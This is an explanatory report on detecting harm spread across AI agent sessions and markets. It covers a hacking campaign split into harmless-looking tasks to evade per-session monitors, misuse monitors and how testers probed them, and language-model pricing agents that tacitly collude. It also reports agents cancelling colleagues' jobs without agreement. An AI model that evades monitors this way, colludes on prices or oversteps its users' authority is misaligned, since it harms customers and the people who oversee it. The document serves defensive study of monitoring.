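Suppose an outside observer wanted to detect a 1-point change in opinion by surveying *n* people exposed to the covert chatbot and *n* people not exposed to it. If opinion is split about evenly, each yes/no answer has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the difference between the two groups' averages has a variance of 2 × 0.25/*n*.

A test at the 5% level requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, a standard error being the standard deviation of the estimated difference. To pass the test 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.8 in total. The number of people needed in each group is therefore

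*n* = 2.8² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000

That is about 78,000 people in total. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so detecting half a point would take about 157,000 people in each group.

An observer can reduce these numbers by asking the same people beforehand and adjusting for their earlier answers, as Velez and colleagues did. Their estimate on the yes/no question came from 2,566 people and had a standard error of 1.36 points. Reducing that error to the required 0.36 points would take about 14.5 times as many people, or roughly 37,000.

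Outside an experiment, there may be no unexposed group. The observer would then have to compare opinion before and after exposure, and a single news story about basic income could easily move everyone by a point. A larger survey wouldn't remove that shift, just as adding agents doesn't remove the effect of a holiday on refunds.

Other signs were easier to detect than the change in opinion. People in the covert group were more likely to report that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. This effect was 0.13 standard deviations, almost four times the effect on their views. They were also less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. An operator that tracked these responses across all its users might notice a problem long before it showed up in a poll, but wouldn't know the cause.

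It would be easier still to examine what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send the same prompts to a chatbot over time and look for more politicised answers. Before the trial, they tested the hidden instruction on 100 opening messages from real conversations. The chatbot brought up basic income in 30% of its replies when told to support it and 23% when told to oppose it. An ordinary chatbot would presumably do so much less often, so an auditor who replayed 100 messages would probably notice the difference. The same instruction was behind all the remarks, so the auditor would need to test only one copy of the chatbot.

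## Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group of hackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The agents did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A handful of the break-ins succeeded.

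The hackers' software used Claude to divide the operation into small technical tasks for separate copies of the agent. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". A monitor that read one session (one continuous conversation with an agent) at a time would mostly have found what looked like routine technical work. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that the hackers had also spread the work over many accounts. He said the parts often seemed benign but together formed a pattern of malicious behaviour.

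One of Anthropic's automated systems prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as they found them and warning the targets. It isn't clear exactly what triggered the first alert. Anthropic credits the "sustained nature of the attack", and Graham mentioned several systems that look for suspicious activity, including classifiers and pattern-matching rules. Joining evidence across sessions revealed the whole campaign, but the first lead may have come from a single session.

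The campaign was split into parts, but at its busiest it ran at several operations a second. A rate-based trigger might have fired at that speed, but legitimate coding agents can work just as fast. Nobody could have learned from an alarm about speed what the requests were for.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, uses the campaign to argue that safety often fails to carry over from single agents to groups. A group can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. Anderson also writes that Anthropic's monitoring failed. That seems too strong, since the system raised an alarm within two weeks, though the alarm presumably came too late for some of the organisations the hackers broke into. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of operating has since spread to every class of attacker the company has investigated,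 from state services to lone individuals.

### What the parts make possible together

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a split task formally. Let *h* be a harm and *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ the requests that make up the task. The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish", and ⊭ means "is not enough to accomplish". The requests form a split task if

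*q*₁ ∪ *q*₂ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, but *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*

Together, the requests are enough to enable the harm, but no single request is. The stalker's five questions about a woman's daily routine fit this definition.

Counting questions fails here because the harm depends on how the answers fit together. If the stalker asks about the weather instead of where she parks, the count is still five, but the answers may no longer be enough to harm her. Another user might ask 500 questions and learn nothing dangerous. A monitor has to assess what the answers together would allow someone to do.

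A monitor can't practically check every possible set of sessions, because 1,000 sessions contain more than 8 trillion different groups of five. It needs a method that takes little computation to choose which sessions to check together, such as grouping similar requests or collecting everything one user has done.

The definition also covers a lot of innocent behaviour. A friend planning a surprise party might ask the same five questions about the woman's routine. The union shows what someone could do but doesn't establish what they intend, so any monitor based on it will sometimes flag honest people.

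### Grouping similar requests across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for AI companies whose users may spread one harmful task over many accounts. "Stateful" means that the monitor keeps information from earlier requests. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. An AI model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A standard monitor does only this.
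2. A program converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this list with the centre of each existing group of conversations. The new conversation joins the closest group, or starts its own if none is close enough.
3. The group stores its suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from, and discards exact copies.
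4. If the request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if its group has collected enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones. It then decides whether to refuse the request.

Suppose the monitor reviews a group of requests once its four highest scores add up to at least 2. Requests from four accounts score 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. None would attract attention alone, but they add up to 2.05, so the language model reads all four together. Like Xie and Siegmund's discounted sum, this method counts several moderate signals without adding up many weak ones. The sum only triggers the review, and the language model then judges whether the parts fit together.

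Grouping also keeps the monitor fast. If a million earlier conversations fall into 1,000 groups, a new request needs 1,000 comparisons instead of a million. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay, because the slow final review is rare.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 harmful campaigns hidden among recordings of harmless coding and web-browsing agents. The campaigns were based on cybersecurity exercises, and each agent in them saw only its own part of the task. The standard and stateful monitors used the same AI model as a judge. Recall is the share of harmful campaigns that a monitor catches, and the false alarm rate here is the share of harmless conversations in which it refuses a request.

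| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful, several settings | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | about 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better at both levels of traffic. When more false alarms were allowed, it caught 85% of campaigns in the heavier traffic while refusing requests in 4.3% of harmless conversations. To catch as many, the standard monitor had to refuse requests in 9% of harmless conversations. The stateful monitor also caught campaigns up to about 30% earlier.

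Brown and colleagues call standard monitors "structurally blind" to harm that shows only across accounts, yet the standard monitor they tested caught 75% of campaigns in the lighter traffic. This is probably because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests. If a campaign has 30 requests and each has a 4.5% chance of looking bad enough to refuse, the monitor will refuse at least one in about 75% of campaigns. The parts of a real task may not all look harmless. The scoring rule also overstates how well both monitors perform, since a campaign that loses one request near the end may already have done most of its damage.

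Brown and colleagues warn that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table shows recall falling for both monitors more clearly than it shows the advantage narrowing, partly because the false alarm rates differ between the two levels. A real AI company would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at that ratio, a false alarm rate of 1.47% means interrupting about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations to look for 272 harmful ones.

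Six testers with full access to the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it, using more than 1,000 user IDs. They exposed two faults that Brown and colleagues tried to fix. Related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring groups, so the final version consults several groups at once. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a group's memory too long and caused false alarms, so the monitor now ranks the stored conversations and shows the language model only the most suspicious.

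The testers unexpectedly found that the monitor also caught many ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because people tend to try variations of the same approach in different sessions. But Brown and colleagues don't think stateful monitoring solves the problem. The monitor can group the parts of a task only if they have enough in common, and a determined attacker may still complete some of the work.

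### Keeping an inventory for each user

The pieces of information needed for one harm may have little in common, as when a burglar wants both a floor plan and the dates of a family's holiday. Another approach is to list in advance what each kind of harm requires, then record which of those items a user has obtained.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks what each user has obtained across sessions. Experts break each harm into the components someone would need to cause it. After every session, an AI model reads the agent's answers and marks which components they supplied. The monitor adds these to an inventory for that user, and flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components of any one harm.

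Suppose the experts list five components, A to E, for one kind of fraud, and the operator flags anyone who has obtained four. A 1 means the user has obtained a component, and a 0 means they haven't.

| Session | Supplied in this session (A B C D E) | Inventory so far (A B C D E) | Components held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 2 |
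| 4 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 | 4 (flag) |

Session 3 supplies A again, which changes nothing. This method still counts, but it counts distinct components of one harm, so a user who obtains A a hundred times still has only one component. An investigator can also see from the flag which components the user has and in which sessions they appeared.

The model that fills in the inventory reads the agent's answers, not the user's requests. Isak and Dressman argue that a request mainly shows what the user claims to want, which can be misleading, while the answers show what the user received. They suggest tracking intent separately so that an operator can decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

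Before testing Magnet, they checked whether splitting a task affects an agent's own refusals. They gave nine AI models two kinds of harmful task, one involving fraudulent emails and the other a home-made weapon. A task counted as successful if the model supplied at least half of its components. On average, 18.7% of tasks succeeded when the whole task was in one message, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when it was spread over separate sessions. Refusals became a smaller share of the failures as the models saw less of the task at once. A few models, including GPT-5.4, didn't follow the pattern.

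Isak and Dressman then compared three detectors on 336 user histories. One judged each session separately. Another picked out the 20 messages in a user's whole history that were most relevant to the listed harms, and asked an AI model for a single verdict on them. The third was Magnet. The table includes precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and F1, which combines precision and recall into one score:

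F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| 20 most relevant messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks, of which the three detectors caught 75, 121 and 126. Nearly all of the improvement came from looking at a user's sessions together. Magnet's lead of five attacks over the next-best detector is too small to show that an inventory is the better method. A stronger argument for the inventory is that it never drops an entry, whereas a detector that keeps only 20 messages may discard one that matters.

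But this can also flag honest users, because their inventories grow too. Suppose the AI model wrongly marks each component in 1 of every 1,000 harmless sessions. After 1,000 sessions, an honest user has about a 63% chance of having any given component wrongly recorded. If the mistakes are independent, about 39% of these users would have at least four of the five components recorded and trigger a flag. Isak and Dressman tested whether extra harmless sessions could hide an attack and found little effect on any of the detectors, but that is a different problem from false flags on honest people who use the system heavily. An operator could reduce these false flags by letting old entries expire, but a patient attacker's early components would expire as well.

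Isak and Dressman acknowledge other limits. They tested only two kinds of harm. Magnet joins sessions by user ID, so it assumes that each attacker uses a single account. They suggest trying identifiers that are harder to multiply, such as payment cards. Magnet also can't detect a kind of harm unless experts have already listed its components. The stateful monitor of Brown and colleagues needs no such lists and works across accounts, but it depends on similarity between the parts. An operator could probably combine the two by keeping an inventory for each group of related accounts.

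The same method might help people who are in danger themselves. Isak and Dressman suggest recording changes in a user's state over weeks or months, such as a delusion that grows stronger with each conversation. Each conversation on its own may not look alarming enough for anyone to offer help.

### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor can correctly identify a harmful task too late to be useful, because nobody can get stolen data back once the agent has sent it to someone. But a monitor that raises the alarm at the first request may interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong.

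Pramod and colleagues measure this with a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it takes the action that achieves the overall goal. In one of their examples, a record of 72 messages numbered from 0, the agent first commits to a harmful act at message 25 and completes the task at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between those two points, so a first flag at message 1 or message 71 would earn none.

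They tested 17 versions of AI monitors on about 6,200 records of agents at work. The records included 582 harmful split tasks, each carried out by one agent in one long conversation, so the monitors didn't have to connect parts from different accounts. The table shows results for four of the monitors on split tasks. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful record a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show results when each monitor can flag at most 10% of harmless records.

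| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful tasks flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent behind the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that one model picks out for another to score | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

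The monitor with the highest AUC has the worst timing in the table. It evaluates the user's apparent intent, so it often raises a flag before the agent has agreed to do anything harmful. Evaluating the agent's action instead lowers AUC very little and more than doubles the share of well-timed flags. The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the best alarm threshold using the same records from which they calculated the figures. When they set thresholds on separate records, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

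Almost all of the badly timed flags came too early. If a flag automatically halts the agent, an early one stops work on thin evidence. If it alerts a person instead, an early flag may be welcome when the task really is harmful, since it leaves time to investigate. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that something harmful had already appeared in the conversation in all but one. Many of these flags came at preparatory steps. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked, so the strict boundary accounts for part of the poor result.

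Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful records and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the point where it first committed to harm in the original. With most of the AI models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies. The flags seem to depend partly on how dangerous a conversation sounds, even when the agent does the right thing. An operator might therefore waste time investigating agents that had already refused, or cut off users whose requests were never fulfilled.

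The benchmark is synthetic, so these percentages may not hold for real agents. A single AI model wrote all the agents' answers and simulated their tools. AI models also chose the message at which each split task's harm window opens, and two of them agreed exactly on only 67.5% of the 40 records that both labelled. A good score also does not show that a monitor would withstand someone deliberately trying to avoid it.

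### When the parts are in different places

Pramod and colleagues extend their definition to teams of agents. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, may give each part of a harmful task to a different agent. No single worker's record is then enough to show the harm, but the orchestrator's record contains every request it made. An operator that runs the whole team should therefore start with the orchestrator's record, since reading it is much easier than combining the records of many workers.

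This helps less when part of the system belongs to someone else. In the espionage campaign, Claude helped divide the work, but the hackers' own software tracked progress and combined the results. Anderson points out a further gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their main protection is their tendency to refuse, and the companies that made them can't watch what happens on other people's computers.

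A fraud that Anthropic uncovered in April 2026 involved several AI companies. An app studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played fictional people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Users paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. That is about 36 messages per character per day, fewer than many real people send.

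The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Joining the conversations would have revealed the scale of the operation but not necessarily the lie, because an investigator also had to know what the apps told their customers. The conversations looked harmless because the deception lay outside them, as well as because each was only part of a larger scheme.

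The studio also hired real people to make video calls and keep customers convinced. A different company's model suggested replies for those workers, and an image-editing model produced pictures for the profiles. Each AI provider could see only the part that ran on its own systems. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and sent details to the other providers so they could look for the rest.

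## Market effects that no single agent causes

Agents in a market can produce a harmful result that nobody wanted, unlike in a split task, where somebody wants the harm. This can happen even if each agent does exactly what its owner asked. A pricing agent that avoids a price war is doing its job well, but customers pay more if the rival's agent avoids one too. An investigator could read both agents' full logs and find no mistake.

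### Why a seller might stop undercutting

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. At competitive prices, each earns $100 a day. If both charge more, each earns $150. If one then undercuts the other, it takes many of the other's customers and earns $180 for a day. The other then cuts its prices too, and from then on both earn $100 a day.

Undercutting gains $30 once and loses $50 every day after that, so it pays only for a seller that cares little about the future. Let δ be the value that a seller places today on a dollar of tomorrow's profit. Keeping the high price is worth 150 + 150δ + 150δ² + …, which adds up to 150/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 180 + 100δ/(1 − δ). The high price is at least as good if

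150/(1 − δ) ≥ 180 + 100δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.375. Almost any business values tomorrow's profit more than that, so both stations may keep their prices high without ever talking to each other. Economists call this tacit collusion.

The faster the rival responds, the less a seller gains by undercutting. If the rival took 30 days to notice, undercutting would gain $900, and 18 days of low prices would cancel that out. If the rival's software checks prices every few minutes, undercutting gains almost nothing. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, give this as a main reason to worry about pricing algorithms.

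### Programs that learned to collude

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn this behaviour by trial and error. In a simulated market, two sellers each used a program that learned by Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation, where a situation is the pair of prices the sellers charged last time. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations with 15 choices in each, so the table has 3,375 entries.

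After each period, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α controls how fast the program replaces old estimates. Suppose α is 0.15, the old estimate is 10, and the estimate from the latest result is 12. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 12 = 10.3. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

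Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means the sellers earn as much as if one company owned them all. With two sellers, the gain was usually between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment, it averaged 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

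High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program might have failed to find a better price. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old high level. The researchers also made the programs give less weight to future profits, and at δ = 0.35 the gain fell to 16%. Both results fit the petrol station example, where high prices last only if sellers expect a response and care about it.

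The programs learned very slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle down at one typical setting, or about eight years at five minutes per period. Profits began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues call the time scale an open issue.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in real prices. German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. No public record shows which stations use it, so in a 2021 draft of the study Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks.

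They then compared margins, meaning the price of a litre minus its wholesale cost and taxes. The average margin in postcodes with two stations was about 8.4 cents. It rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, where both stations adopted the software, but didn't measurably change where only one did.

Margins rose slowly. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted the software, too little to distinguish from chance, then 1.2 cents higher in the next six months and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Stations also became 18 percentage points more likely to match a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to match a price rise. This fits the idea that the software learned to make undercutting unprofitable.

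The size of the effect is quite uncertain. Only about 100 of almost 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall rise runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents. Other accounts of the study put the increase at 28% (a 2020 draft by Assad), 30% (a webinar announcement from MSI, a marketing research institute, 2024) and almost 40% (Clark and Ershov). But all of these accounts locate the increase in markets where every station had adopted.

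Counting price changes would have been a poor way to detect the harm. At stations where the number of daily changes shifted, it rose from about six to nine. That is 1.5 times the old rate, but Microsoft's spike detector raises even a low-severity alarm only when the score reaches 2. A more sensitive detector would have gone off when the software arrived, a year before most of the increase in margins. It would also have flagged stations with no local rivals, whose average margins didn't measurably rise.

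The study can't show how the prices rose, because nobody outside the companies knows what the software does. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems. If both stations in a town used it, the shared software might have coordinated their prices without either program learning to punish the other. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the software that stations use, partly to tell these explanations apart.

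### Language models as price setters

Q-learning programs have to learn each market from scratch, whereas language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two language-model agents in a simulated market and told them in plain language to maximise long-term profit. The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. In an August 2026 update, Fish and colleagues report the same result with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in the original experiments.

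Small differences in the instructions had large effects. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. A shop owner could easily write either sentence without thinking about collusion.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices high. They rewound the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than before, so reasoning about price wars seems to be part of the cause.

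Agents can also divide a market among themselves instead of raising prices directly. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models each sold several products and came to specialise in different ones, again without communicating. Reading the agents' reasoning isn't a sufficient safeguard. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found across nine models that an agent's reasoning can accurately describe how it sets prices even when those prices are above the competitive level.

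### Would it happen in a real market?

Most of these experiments use two identical sellers with long horizons, conditions that are close to ideal for collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed these conditions one at a time, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents in the table are instructed to maximise long-term profit.

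| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
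| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The critics therefore have a good case about markets with many sellers, or with sellers that differ greatly. This kind of collusion is probably a small risk with an online shop that has 30 competitors. Entry by new firms also reduces collusion. When Calvano and colleagues let a seller enter and leave their market at random, the profit gain fell below 60%.

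But variety doesn't always protect customers. Two sizes of the same model kept prices almost as high as two identical agents did, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Prices were higher with three sellers than with two. Fish and colleagues report that their results held with random noise, a mix of different pricing agents, and instructions to discount the future. The experiments partly disagree on how much variety it takes to restore competition.

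Two patient agents earn more than two short-sighted ones, so sellers have little reason to change their agents' instructions to favor short horizons. This limits how well short horizons work as a remedy.

The field evidence is narrow as well. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews studies that link pricing software to higher prices, including on Amazon, but few of them involve language models. The worry is strongest for local markets where many people depend on two or three sellers for petrol, groceries or medicine.

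### Agents that make the same choice

Agents can also do harm by making the same sensible choice at the same time. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had a job to run. Option A could complete six jobs and option B could complete two, so together they could complete eight of the nine. When the agents, all using one model, saw the same record of an earlier success, all nine chose A in all 24 trials. Each time, three jobs failed while B's two places went unused.

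The same information gave each agent the same high chance of choosing A, so the average loss could arise without agents copying one another. The experimenters' predictions, which assumed that agents with these shared chances choose independently, accounted for that loss.

One remedy is to give each agent a different input. In another version of the experiment, each agent received a private random number and had to choose B if the number was below 0.22. On average, this sends about two of the nine agents to B. If all the others choose A, the expected number of completed jobs rises from 6 to about 7.4. It stays below 8 because chance sometimes sends too many or too few agents to B.

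A shared warning, like a shared success, can lead many agents to make the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic message made the same poor choice of road. Groups that included people had lower total costs, perhaps because people's choices varied more, although the experiment didn't isolate that cause. Agents in these mixed groups could still do badly. In one setting with a high share of agents, their journeys averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 for people.

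Similarity between agents might matter more in finance, where their choices move prices. Suppose a million households use agents built on the same model to manage their savings. The agents read the same gloomy forecast, and each sells a few of its household's shares. Prices fall a little. The next day's news reports the fall, so the agents sell a few more. Each sale is small and arguably prudent, and no agent trades unusually often.

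### What a stock-market halt does about a slow fall

US stock exchanges have market-wide circuit breakers, which compare the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its previous close. If the index falls by 7% or 13%, all trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. If it falls by 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day.

Suppose the savings agents push the index down by 2% a day, starting from 1,000. The exchange measures each day's fall from the previous day's close, so the measured fall never exceeds 2% and no circuit breaker trips. After 20 trading days the index is at 1,000 × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 668, about a third below where it started.

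The previous close is an extreme case of an updating baseline. The detector in the section on drift moved its baseline 10% of the way towards each new reading, while the exchange moves its baseline all the way to the latest close every day. If the breaker kept the starting level of 1,000 as its baseline, the fall would pass the 7% threshold on day 4, the 13% threshold on day 7 and the 20% threshold on day 12.

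Exchanges probably should not adopt such a rule, because circuit breakers are meant for panics, when traders need a few minutes to check the news, cancel mistaken orders and find buyers. When prices fall slowly, traders can do this every evening.

A slow fall may also be legitimate. The S&P 500 lost about a quarter of its value between January and October 2022, as interest rates rose, but never fell more than about 4% in a day. Repeated halts would have kept people from selling without changing what the companies were worth. A regulator would need to know whether the selling came from many independent judgements or from copies of one model. The index can't show that, but trading records from several markets might.

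### Sharing a limited resource

The irrigation pumps show how agents can ruin something that all their owners need. Suppose an extra hour of pumping earns a farm $10 but lowers the water table enough to add $30 to the later pumping bills of 1,000 farms combined. The farm that pumps pays only 3 cents of that, so an agent told to maximise the farm's income will run the pump. If every farm pumps for 100 extra hours, the farms earn an extra $1 million but add $3 million to their later pumping bills.

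A fixed quota prevents this kind of overuse, but the users still have to divide the quota well. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in four simulated settings. In each one, they compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with a team in which every user had a separate agent and the agents could communicate. The settings were:

- researchers sharing an overnight budget of AI tokens that was too small for all their jobs;
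- programmers trying to get changes into shared software before a deadline;
- urgent patients seeking appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- people arranging group meals and trips through personal assistants.

The table shows results for two Claude models. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without causing another patient to lose theirs.

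| Setting | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software deadline | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the personal-assistant setting, one user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

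The failures were mostly stalling and poor coordination rather than overuse. In one version of the token task, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million, so someone had to decide which jobs mattered most, but often nobody did. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took action fell from 66% to 10%. A rate-based trigger would not have flagged an idle team.

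GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank jobs belonging to their users' colleagues, without agreement, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An alarm for every cancelled job would protect individual researchers, but it could also flag some of the runs that turned out better for the group.

The personal assistants often failed because of timing. In 94 to 99% of completed orders and bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request, but the request was in its context only 47 to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a simple check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

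Separate agents can also do better than a coordinator. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In the token task, adding an agent to lead the others helped teams of every size. The problem is often fixable, but each setting needed a different fix, and when the agents belong to strangers, there may be no one who can impose one.

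Paliskara and colleagues could measure the loss because they also gave the same requests to a coordinator. A real clinic knows only how many patients it treated on time, not how many it would have treated with a different arrangement of agents.

### Finding the right comparison

That missing record is a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened otherwise. Every method of detecting a market effect needs one, because a price of $2 or a queue of 40 patients is harmful only if it would have been lower without the agents' effect on one another.

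The simplest screen tracks margins over cost. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline could have picked up a slow rise like the one at the German stations. But sellers' margins also rise when rents go up, when demand grows, or when software predicts demand more accurately. Collusion can also raise margins without AI. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes large petrol companies in Melbourne that coordinated prices through a data-sharing platform and raised margins by about 30% over seven years.

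Assad and colleagues partly addressed this problem by looking at stations without local rivals. Better demand predictions should help those stations too, but a loss of competition can't, because they had none to lose. Their average margins hardly changed, which makes better prediction a less likely explanation.

A regulator can also compare markets with agents to markets without them. Suppose margins rise from 8.4 to 12.1 cents in towns where both stations adopt pricing software, and from 8.4 to 8.9 cents in towns where neither does. The estimated effect of the software is the difference between the two rises, 3.7 − 0.5 = 3.2 cents. This estimate is valid only if margins in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the software.

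German petrol stations that adopted pricing software tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so they weren't directly comparable with stations that didn't. A simple comparison found almost no effect on margins. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's other stations that had, since head office presumably doesn't choose software for the whole country because of conditions at one station. With this adjustment, they found that adoption raised margins by about 9% on average. The method could still mislead if head office changed its pricing policy at the same time as it introduced the software. It also can't be used once every town has the software, because there are no towns without it to compare.

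Price-variance screens flag prices that are too steady. Competing sellers adjust their prices to each other and to their costs, while members of a cartel may prefer to leave an agreed price alone. The usual measure is the standard deviation of a price divided by its mean. For a product that averages $2.00, a drop in the standard deviation from 8 cents to 2 cents lowers the ratio from 4% to 1%, which might prompt an investigator to take a look. The investigator would still need to know how steady the price should have been, since a steady wholesale cost could be the only reason it didn't vary more.

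This screen for frozen prices may work less well on algorithms than on people. More than a third of the simulated markets of Calvano and colleagues ended in repeating price cycles instead of constant prices, yet profits were high. German stations changed their prices more often after adopting software, and by early 2026 they were changing them more than 20 times a day, according to ZEW's *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026). The screen could easily pass such a market as competitive.

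An operator can measure how similar agents are by giving many of them the same information and recording how often they make the same choice. A high rate of agreement does not prove that the agents influence each other. Two agents that each choose A over B 90% of the time will agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, even if neither influences the other. In the experiment with nine jobs, a shared tendency of this kind was enough to cause the loss.

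Agents can also be right to make the same choice. If a bridge has collapsed, they should all avoid it. The useful comparison is with a more varied group that has the same information, such as people or agents built on several models. The traffic experiment did this by giving people and agents the same warning. Operators could run similar trials before releasing a new agent to thousands of customers, because an agent that chooses sensibly when tested alone may still crowd a road when everyone uses it.

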